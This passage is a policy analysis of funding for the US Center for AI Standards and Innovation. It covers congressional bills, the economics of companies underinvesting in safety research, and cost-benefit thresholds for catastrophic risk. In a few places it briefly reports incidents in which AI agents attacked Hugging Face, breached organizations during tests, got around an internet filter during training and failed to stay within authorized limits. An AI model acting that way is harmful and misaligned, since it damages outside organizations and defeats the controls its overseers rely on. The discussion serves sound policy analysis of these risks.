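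By mid-September the House had not voted on H.R. 9363. Obernolte suggested combining it with related bills for a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Kratsios in January and in July

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified about CAISI at both 2026 hearings. On January 14 he supported making the center permanent but wanted it to "focus on what NIST is really good at," by which he meant standards. He argued that good standards would help AI spread through many industries, MeriTalk reported.

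Kratsios's emphasis was different six months later, when Obernolte asked him on July 22 whether the center had adequate resources. He replied that it "can certainly benefit from more resources." He said it needed skilled people to test and evaluate models, and that the government struggles to recruit them.

The two statements are compatible, since Kratsios was describing the center's purpose in January and answering a question about its budget in July. But his emphasis had shifted from standards to testing, and the rest of the administration had made a similar shift. A June 2 executive order directed agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The administration also requested $27 million for CAISI, with most of the increase going to rapid testing, so Kratsios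 was supporting a policy the White House already had.

He supported funding for CAISI as an exception to a policy of restraint, not as part of a bigger science budget in general. At the same July hearing, according to Kuo, he argued that the government should judge its research by the returns to the country rather than by the amount spent.

### Fiscal restraint

The Senate Appropriations Committee described its entire draft fiscal 2027 bill as "responsible spending" that balances science against law enforcement, national security and space exploration with limited resources. The White House described its proposed cut to NIST as an attack on waste.

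Concern about the national debt has almost no bearing on CAISI, because the $27 million requested for the center is about 0.03 percent of the $81.06 billion in regular spending in the Senate draft. Even $100 million would be about 0.12 percent.

Appropriators have a fixed total to spend in the commerce, justice and science bill. If they kept NIST's laboratories at the level in the House bill, raising CAISI's funding from about $11 million to $100 million would require cutting about $89 million from other work, or 12 percent of the laboratory budget. A physicist at NIST could accept the arguments for AI safety research and still object to funding it this way.

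Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, made a related objection at the January hearing. She said the administration's proposed cuts for fiscal 2026 would have eliminated 500 jobs in NIST's laboratories and hindered the agency's AI work. The AI staff depend on the rest of the agency for buildings, equipment and colleagues in neighboring fields such as cybersecurity, even if budget documents list AI as a separate program.

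### The fear that a testing center becomes a regulator

Conservatives had objected to the policy behind the institute before Trump returned to office. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which set many of the institute's tasks, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Lutnick made a similar criticism when he renamed the institute in 2025, complaining about censorship and regulation.

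The concern resurfaced with the Great American AI Act. Republicans said regulation could undermine innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, argued in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, according to Solender. These objections are to rules for companies, so they apply to CAISI's budget only if testing leads to regulation.

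In January, Obernolte said CAISI's evaluations were essential to "creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators," meaning agencies that already oversee particular industries. He did not want CAISI to regulate anyone, but a critic could reasonably reply that a tool for regulators makes regulation easier, whichever agency uses it.

The drafters of H.R. 9363 tried to address this worry:

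- The center's director would have no power to write or enforce rules.
- No federal, state, local or tribal government could use information that a company gives the center to regulate that company's related activities.
- The center could not publish that information without the company's consent.
- The law creating the center would expire after five years.

These protections are substantial, although a later Congress could remove them. But if companies can keep secret the information they share with the center, outside scientists may be unable to check the center's findings or build on them. The bill lets the director publish evaluations but does not require it.

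The fear is more reasonable when it concerns Congress as a whole. On November 10 Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to require government reviews of powerful models before release. The National Security Agency would conduct the reviews under rules written by the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. The bill shows that some lawmakers now want testing to decide whether a company may release a model, though it does not turn CAISI into a regulator. Opponents of mandatory reviews can vote against them and still support voluntary tests, and the bill is an even weaker reason to oppose grants for interpretability research.

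### Companies' responsibility and the "hoax"

Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has said developers should do much of the work. He told CNBC on October 12 that "the industry bears a lot of responsibility here" for making sure its products are safe before release. MeriTalk reported that he also pointed to existing product liability laws. Trump took a similar position in September when he asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

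It is fair to expect companies to pay to secure their own products, since customers and investors benefit from them and taxpayers should not have to cover an ordinary cost of doing business. But that does not settle who should check the products. The Associated Press compared AI with cars. Carmakers pay for their own safety engineering, while government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set standards. Kupor accepted part of this reasoning when he said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work."

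Kupor's argument is also weaker against research than against testing. A company can reasonably pay to fix a flaw in its own model, but it has less responsibility for a general method that would help its competitors find the same flaw.

Trump has rejected the most extreme warnings altogether. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of several rival companies agreed. Two days later Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "hoax." He asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

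Executives' motives are worth questioning, particularly when new rules could also hurt their smaller competitors. But those motives do not show whether an AI system can escape control, and Trump gave no technical reason to think it cannot. His remark also does not address most of the case for CAISI. Someone who thinks a takeover is impossible can still worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Trump administration's own request for the center is based largely on such national security risks.

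### New duties without new money

Congress can give an agency more work without giving it a larger budget. The clearest example is the June 25 markup of H.R. 9363. According to the House Science Committee, members adopted amendments that gave the center work on standards for AI agents, interpretability research and assessments of autonomous AI research. These amendments authorized no additional money, and the sponsors of three others on funding and staff withdrew them: Obernolte's for $100 million, his proposal to let the center hire as many technical experts as it needed, and another funding amendment from Lofgren.

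Seven of the ten bills the committee approved that day, including H.R. 9363, would assign work to NIST. Besides CAISI's duties, NIST would have to prepare guidelines on federal data for training AI, run a program for reporting flaws in AI systems and develop better ways to measure data centers' energy and water use. Each task may be worthwhile, but they would all compete for the same staff and laboratory budget.

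The Frontier Act raises this problem on a larger scale. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 as a stand-alone bill drawn from their earlier draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Frontier developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. WLRN reported that a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license the auditors, and that the commerce secretary could restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk."

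All of this would require government experts who could judge whether an auditor was competent, an incident report was complete and a risk was imminent. The June draft combined companies' duty to report incidents to CAISI with $100 million a year for the center, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. After the split, the safety duties went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in the Frontier Act, while CAISI's authorization went to the Science Committee at a fifth of the amount. The House could now pass the safety duties without passing CAISI's authorization.

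Republican Senators John Thune of South Dakota and Ted Cruz of Texas have worked with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, to revise an AI safety bill from 2023. WLRN, citing Politico, reported that draft versions would make AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harms of their models. This would also create work for the government. A court or agency deciding whether a company had done enough would need accepted ways of testing models, and NIST is an obvious source for them.

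Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and lawmakers are still proposing more duties. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the Frontier Act, perhaps without Obernolte, to add audits of recursive self-improvement.

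## The argument that AI companies will underinvest in safety research

Most members of Congress who defend CAISI's budget do so because they want someone to test AI models. Economists have an older argument for public research, which does not depend on China, rogue agents or the needs of the military. Applied to AI developers, it goes like this:

1. Rivals can use a company's safety findings at no extra cost.
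2. A developer bears only part of the harm its system may cause.
3. It therefore stops investing while more research would still benefit society by more than it costs.
4. Public money can fill the gap.

### What Nelson and Arrow argued

Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow worked out the economics behind this argument around 1960. In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Nelson reasoned that a company spends on research until the last dollar brings in only a dollar. If other people also benefit from that last dollar, society would gain from more spending. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson recalled that he had preferred universities and public laboratories for basic research because they are more likely to publish what they find.

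*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why companies spend too little on research. Research is risky, and a company cannot fully insure itself against failure. A company also cannot keep all the value of a discovery, since competitors learn from its products and hire its staff. Finally, knowledge costs very little to share, so any price that rewards the discoverer also keeps some people from using it.

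Arrow's example was the discovery that a metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge companies that use the metal, but the discoverer could hardly charge an inventor who then tests related metals and finds a better one. Arrow therefore expected underinvestment to be greatest in basic research, which is used mainly in further research.

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. A company can exclude others from a safety finding for a while by keeping it secret, but then the finding does less good. If one developer learns how to keep its agents inside a test environment and tells nobody, its rivals' agents may go on escaping.

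### A $10 million project

Suppose a safety project would cost an AI company $10 million and avert $100 million of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). Society would come out $90 million ahead. But suppose the company would bear only 5 percent of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. The project would then save the company $5 million, less than it costs, so the company would decline it even if nobody there was reckless or mistaken.

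The same developer would still do a lot of safety research. It would fund any project that averts more than $20 of harm per dollar, because 5 percent of $20 is $1. It would turn down projects that avert between $1 and $20 of harm per dollar, even though they would benefit society. So AI companies can employ safety researchers and still underinvest, but the fact that they employ them doesn't show how large the gap is.

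Now add a second developer, whose system carries the same risk and which could copy the result for free. The project would avert $200 million of harm, but the first developer's benefit is still only $5 million. Whether the two could solve the problem themselves depends on how much of the harm each bears for its own system:

| Share of harm each developer bears | Benefit to each | Result of paying the full $10 million alone | Result for each of splitting the cost |
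| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | $5 million | Loses $5 million | Breaks even |
| 8 percent | $8 million | Loses $2 million | Gains $3 million |
| 12 percent | $12 million | Gains $2 million | Gains $7 million |
| 100 percent | $100 million | Gains $90 million | Gains $95 million |

At 8 percent, the developers need an agreement because neither will pay alone. At 12 percent, either would pay if it had to, but each would rather wait for the other to pay and gain the full $12 million. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes the same problem in other industries, where companies "free-ride" on discoveries that spill over from their competitors.

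A developer that bears all of the harm it causes saves at most $10 million by waiting for the other to do the research, and it risks being left with $100 million of expected harm. One of the two would therefore probably go ahead with the research. In this example, free copying matters much less once developers bear most of the harm they cause.

### Research that sells and research that does not

The argument is weakest for work that makes a chatbot follow instructions, because customers want a product that does what they ask. If the $10 million project also brought in $7 million in sales, the developer's total benefit would be $12 million, so it would go ahead. A rival that copied the method quickly could take some of those sales, but being first may still bring in enough to justify the project.

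Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the same logic to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Hallucinations make businesses reluctant to use AI for important work, so a company that eliminated them would have a large advantage. Trout expects competition to produce considerable safety investment wherever frequent faults cost customers money.

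*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more mixed conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The businesses bear the cost when the chatbot makes a mistake, for example by giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking. The businesses and the supplier can both pay for more safety training. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

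However, the company that builds the underlying model may invest too little even in safety research that sells. It has to bargain with each business over its fee, so it collects only part of what the research is worth to them. Under subscription pricing, a company with half the bargaining power would collect about half of that value. Tsoy's economic model excludes catastrophic risks, so the result applies only to everyday faults.

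Companies have a weaker incentive to prevent rare catastrophic misuse. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, most victims would not be the company's customers and could not have protected themselves by choosing another product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

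A company also cannot lose more than it has. Suppose the $100 million of expected harm comes from a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Even if the law made a company worth $500 billion liable for all the harm, its expected loss would be only $5 million, the same 5 percent as before. Legal scholars call such a company "judgment-proof." Trout notes that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect.

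Free copying matters less here, so the case for public money depends mainly on who would suffer the harm. A filter built to stop one model from answering questions about pathogens may take a lot of work to adapt to another, though methods for testing such filters should transfer more easily.

The opposite is true of basic interpretability research. A method developed on one company's model may also work on a rival's, and much of the method's value lies in research that other people do later. This is close to the problem Arrow described.

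Yet companies have paid for some of this research. Trout traces the serious study of circuits inside neural networks to work by Cammarata and colleagues around 2020. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which let them publish it. Nelson's later work helps explain why a company might do this. He came to see that scientists often do basic research with a practical problem in mind, and that his 1959 paper had separated basic research from practical problems too sharply.

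Interpretability may also help developers build better products. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that it could improve oversight but also make more powerful and riskier applications possible. That potential gives companies a reason to fund some of the work themselves, and it is also a reason for Congress to check whether a grant might speed up risky applications. The underinvestment argument is still fairly strong for interpretability, especially for methods with no obvious use in a product. It would be hard to use the same argument to defend a federal grant for making chatbots more obedient, even if the applicant called it alignment research.

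### Customers, courts and reputation

AI companies can reply that they already have good reasons to invest in safety. Customers stop using products that fail, courts can award damages, and a well-known accident can drive away investors and staff.

A company's reputation can depend on its competitors' conduct, because people often judge an industry as a whole. Trout notes that after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a public and regulatory backlash hurt the entire American nuclear industry. A careful AI developer could likewise suffer for a careless competitor's accident, which gives it a reason to share safety findings with that competitor. But the careless company has less reason to improve if others will share the damage.

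According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), economic theory and research in other industries suggested that AI companies would underinvest in safety, but direct studies of the AI market were lacking. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research, as well as OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which had worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Both are weak evidence, since experts may want more money for their field regardless and a company can move safety work to other teams.

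OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses to their 2026 incidents are more informative. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held its largest planned training run until August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On August 26, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on the attack (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026), and competitors could read them for free.

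Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably reduced their revenue, so it is hard to argue that the companies had no private reason to care about safety.

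But the pauses in July and August came after outsiders had been harmed. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On September 20, about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run, one of its agents got around an internet filter during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI may have done too little research on containing its agents, or the problem may just be difficult. Pausing is also not the same as doing research, because a company may use the time only to repair its own systems.

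Competition seems to have limited what the companies would promise in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the argument that companies will underinvest in safety well. The incidents suggest that developers respond quickly to accidents that people can trace to them, but are much weaker evidence that developers will pay to prevent a kind of disaster that has not happened yet.

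### Who should pay

Even if companies underinvest, taxpayers don't necessarily have to make up the difference. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that does not have to make a profit, should finance research, but warned that it would be hard to decide how much to spend and to spend it efficiently. Nelson later found it simplistic to explain public research only by market failure, because one also has to explain why universities and public laboratories are good at it.

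The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of federal support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to research subsidies. Its conclusion is nonetheless that companies would do too little research without government support. That is a reason to take public funding seriously, but Congress could also make developers bear more of the harm or pay for the research themselves:

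| Policy | Who pays | What research would probably result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | The developer responsible, after harm occurs | Work on harms that victims can trace to its products |
| Regulation | Every developer under the rules | Work that helps developers pass the required tests |
| Fee on developers | Every developer that owes the fee | Shared testing or research, depending on who spends the money |
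| General taxation | Taxpayers | Open research, including work with no current product in view |

Under the first three, customers may cover some of the cost through higher prices.

Liability is attractive for ordinary accidents because it makes the responsible company pay without requiring Congress to choose research projects. It works less well for a disaster whose damages exceed the company's assets. It also does not solve the copying problem, because competitors can reduce their own legal risk by copying a general safety method that one developer paid for.

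Regulation can protect a careful developer from a careless one that undercuts it. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never lowers total safety investment and can raise it, though very strict rules could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, but a real regulator would need reliable tests. Developing them would require some of the research that CAISI does, even if companies pay to comply.

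Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, proposes another way to make developers pay, which is to require them to insure against catastrophes. A single insurer covering several developers could fund research that all of them would use, much as American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates vehicles' crash safety. But Trout doubts that insurers would pay for speculative new ways of building AI, which would not reduce claims on existing products, and calls public grants "essential" for that kind of exploratory work.

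A fee on developers could pay for the same research as a general tax. The underinvestment argument is a reason to fund work that companies neglect, but not a reason for taxpayers rather than developers to pay for it. It is fairer for developers to pay, since they create the risk. Blomquist and colleagues raise a similar concern, warning that treating AI safety as everyone's responsibility could make the leading companies less accountable.

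Several proposals would charge the industry. Tsoy suggests subsidizing the model supplier's safety work and taxing the companies involved to recover part of the cost. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Developers would probably also pay for the audits in Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act.

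Under a 1992 law, the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies fees and uses the money to review their products. The companies pay because they cannot sell a new drug without the agency's approval. CAISI has less leverage because its testing agreements are voluntary, so a developer that had to pay for each test could stop participating.

A levy on all large developers, whether or not CAISI tests their models, would avoid this problem, and it could be small. A charge of 0.01 percent on the roughly $725 billion in capital spending that the four technology giants planned for 2026 would raise $72.5 million, well over twice what the administration requested for CAISI. The main danger is that CAISI might become reluctant to criticize the developers that fund it. Congress could reduce that risk by collecting the levy through the Treasury and setting CAISI's budget separately, but CAISI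 would then still depend on annual appropriations.

### When each country waits for another

Safety knowledge spreads between countries as easily as between companies. Blomquist and colleagues argue that governments may therefore invest too little, each hoping to use research that others have paid for. A government may also fear that while it spends on safety, a competitor will spend on more powerful AI. A member of Congress could reasonably ask why Americans should pay for research that UK AISI might do and publish anyway.

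For many projects, the United States would benefit enough to pay alone. Suppose it would suffer a quarter of the $100 million of expected harm in the earlier example. Averting that harm is worth $25 million to Americans, so the $10 million project is worthwhile even if no other country contributes. A country that would suffer 2 percent of the harm gains only $2 million and would do better to wait or join a shared program. Economists call a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide a public good by itself. The United States is probably such a member for a lot of AI safety research, since the cost is small relative to its economy and it has many of the leading developers. It can still save money by dividing the work with Britain instead of duplicating it.

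How much one country can achieve alone depends on the problem. A reliable way to prove that an AI system will behave as intended would help everyone, whoever discovered it, so it could make sense to fund a few strong teams heavily. Common testing standards need contributions from many countries, because developers could otherwise move to places with looser rules. If an unsafe system built in one country can cause damage anywhere, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. American grants cannot solve that problem unless developers abroad also use the results.

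Some safety findings also help people build more capable AI, so governments may not want to share them with rivals. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing through trusted intermediaries, or publishing the main safety principles while withholding sensitive details. If Congress paid for a method of keeping AI agents under control and then classified it, other countries could not benefit from American spending, but Americans would remain exposed to accidents abroad that the method could have prevented.

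## How large a budget the risk would justify

Even if companies neglect some safety research and other governments leave it to the United States, Congress still has to decide how much to fund. Economists start by multiplying the reduction in the probability of a harm by the value of avoiding that harm. A program is worthwhile if the result exceeds its cost. For example, a $1 million warning system that lowers the chance of a $500 million flood by 1 percentage point prevents $5 million in damage on average, so it is worthwhile.

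### Breaking even at 2 in 100 million

Federal agencies value the prevention of deaths using a dollar figure called the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies mostly infer the amount from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

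At $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million people in the United States would cost $3.4 quadrillion. A $100 million program, the size Obernolte wanted for CAISI, would break even if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by about 3 in 100 million. The figure of $10 million per life is common but out of date. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million, which lowers the break-even reduction to about 2 in 100 million. A program at CAISI's actual limit of $10 million would need a reduction of about 2 in a billion.

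Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later. At 7 percent a year, the highest rate Shulman and Thornley consider, averting a death ten years from now counts about half as much as averting one today, so the threshold doubles to a still tiny 4 in 100 million.

Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that this method treats human extinction as the sum of individual deaths. People might value extinction differently, and their choices about jobs and seat belts don't show how.

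Shulman and Thornley apply the test to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and heavy discounting, they put the benefit to Americans at $646 billion, without counting future generations.

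AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the package. On the same assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. But the 0.1-point reduction is a judgment about the whole package, and the nuclear and pandemic measures could be responsible for all of it.

### Jones's much larger budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers how much society should spend if it could choose any amount. He starts with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones gives the comparison only limited weight because the pandemic was short and few people think 4 percent was the ideal amount.

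In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Without any spending the risk is 1 percent. Half of that is beyond anyone's power to remove. Each year's worth of GDP spent on the other half cuts what remains of it by half:

| Total spending | Remaining chance of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 percent |
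| One year's GDP | 0.75 percent |
| Two years' GDP | 0.625 percent |

The person values only their own remaining life, at $10 million today. With these baseline assumptions, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent. He then varies one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Baseline | Best yearly budget with a lower value | Best yearly budget with a higher value |
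| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk without spending | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (share of 20%) | 20.8% (share of 80%) |
| Removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 7.2% (20% eliminated) | 12.5% (80% eliminated) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

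The first two assumptions change the answer most, by 14.9 points each. They affect the model's result only through their product, which is the amount of risk that money can remove. More effective spending does not always justify a bigger budget, because beyond a certain level of effectiveness, less money is enough. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the baseline budget to 29.5 percent.

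Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks from zero to 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP (more than $310 billion a year) in 65.1 percent. Fewer than one run in fifty fell in between. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

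### The baseline does not seem to pay for itself

Jones's baseline appears to fail the simple test at the start of this section. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, ten years of spending at 15.8 percent would cost each person about $134,000. The chance of extinction would fall by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life, or a quarter of the cost.

The likely cause is that the model credits the budget with ten years of results but seems to count only one year of cost. If so, the best budget in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Some of the simulations would still support heavy spending because they include larger risks and more effective measures.

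This check uses the figures in the March 2025 draft, and Jones may have an answer to it. Chevalier called Jones's main conclusion seemingly "incontrovertible" and did not raise the problem. Jones kept the conclusion of at least 1 percent of GDP in the abstract of the published chapter. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, his percentages are a poor guide to a budget.

The check doesn't show that a $100 million program would fail. Jones had to guess what spending on the scale of the whole economy would achieve. The first $100 million could achieve much more per dollar than the average for that spending if it went to good projects that nobody else was funding, or it could achieve nothing. For a budget of CAISI's size, the most important assumption is how well the research works.

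Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also arrive at a huge figure, finding that society should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year even if the risk is at the very bottom of the range AI experts give. However, they compare a future with risky AI to one in which the danger is gone, so their figure is what complete safety would be worth, and no research grant can offer that. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that models of this kind also assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

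### How a useless program could pass

A program that does nothing fails the test because it doesn't lower the risk. But its manager can always claim a reduction of 2 in 100 million, and no experiment could disprove the claim. The same reasoning would support any number of rival programs.

The best reply is to break the claim into steps that people can argue about. Take some invented numbers for a $100 million program:

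- The chance that AI kills everyone in the country within a decade is 1 in 1,000.
- The chance that such a disaster would depend on a flaw the program studies is 1 in 100.
- The chance that the program finds a remedy that developers use, and would not have had otherwise, is 1 in 100.

Multiplied together, these give a reduction of 10 in 100 million, five times the break-even point. If the last two chances are only 1 in 1,000 each, the reduction is 1 in a billion and the program falls short by a factor of 20. So the test can reject a weak program, provided that somebody other than the applicant picks the numbers. It works better for comparing programs than for defending a single one. (Research that helped people build riskier AI could also raise the probability, and an increase of 2 in 100 million would be just as hard to notice.)

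### Probabilities that nobody has measured

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, which is itself a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of the three ways to convince a skeptic of a probability works here. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do with accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, but none exists. The third is personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other subjects put it at 0.38 percent.

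A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one. Deaths caused by AI so far are also a poor guide. titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on these deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

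Narayanan and Kapoor compare this calculation to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If the possible loss is large enough, almost any made-up probability will justify almost any policy.

This is a serious objection to spending 1 percent of GDP, but a much weaker one to modest research grants. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned about costly restrictions on AI development, and they recommend policies that would be helpful "even if the risk is negligible." Research that makes AI agents more predictable could meet that standard. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to them by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that explicit probabilities at least let others see who predicts AI progress accurately. That is true of events in the next year or two, and Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use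 for such forecasts, but it doesn't justify an estimate of extinction by 2100.

### Other uses of the money

A program that passes the test may still not be the best use of $100 million. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. The commenter wrote partly with AI, so the figure is only a rough guide. At that price, $100 million would save 20,000 people. To save as many Americans on average, a safety program would have to lower the chance of the whole US population dying by about 6 in 100,000, nearly 3,000 times the reduction needed to break even.

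Shulman and Thornley compare their package with federal transportation and environmental rules, and expect it to save American lives at a lower cost than many of those rules. This comparison is fairer than one with health charities abroad, which do not compete with CAISI for money in the commerce, justice and science bill. CAISI's nearest competitors are NIST's other laboratories, most of which do not exist to save lives. A member of Congress who prefers quantum science to AI safety therefore needs a measure other than lives saved to compare them.

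### Slowing down instead of doing research

Jones uses "mitigation" for anything that lowers the risk. Jones's slides from August 2025 list slowing AI down while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow systems for fields such as medicine. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, claiming that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. The Covid-19 comparison is also weak as an argument for research, because the 4 percent of GDP was mostly output that people lost by staying home, which resembles the cost of a slowdown more than a laboratory's budget.

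If Gans is right, research has not yet produced a cheaper method, which is a good reason to look for one. A government that slowed AI down would also need research to decide which systems to hold back and when to stop. But the amount people would pay to be safe is only an upper limit on what research is worth, because it doesn't show whether the research would make them safer.

### The case without extinction

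The calculation also works for harms that nobody considers far-fetched. The cyberattacks here are invented examples. The pandemic is Covid-19, which cost the United States about $16 trillion, according to an estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite.

| Harm avoided | Break-even cut in its yearly chance, $10 million budget | Break-even cut in its yearly chance, $100 million budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
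| Cyberattack costing $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Cyberattack costing $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Cyberattack costing $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemic as costly as Covid-19 | 6 in 10 million | 6 in a million |

Suppose AI creates a 5 percent chance each year of a $10 billion cyberattack. CAISI's current $10 million budget would pay for itself if the center prevented one such attack in fifty. At the requested $27 million, it would have to prevent about one in nineteen, and at $100 million, one in five. One in five is a lot to expect of a research and testing center, especially since attacks that companies would have stopped themselves don't count.

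Pandemics make the larger budget easier to defend. If AI added 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of another Covid-scale pandemic, the expected cost would be $16 billion a year, and a $100 million program would need to remove less than 1 percent of that to break even. Shulman and Thornley use the same approach for their pandemic measures, relying on the historical rate of roughly one pandemic of that size per century rather than on forecasts of unprecedented events. AI's contribution to the danger is still a guess, but it takes much less speculation to estimate than the chance of extinction.

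The case for funding CAISI at its present level, or at the level the administration requested, does not depend on extreme risk. A $100 million budget is defensible without it if AI could plausibly contribute to a pandemic or a very large cyberattack. But to justify Jones's $310 billion with $10 billion cyberattacks alone, the spending would have to prevent 31 of them every year.

### What Congress pays to avoid asteroids

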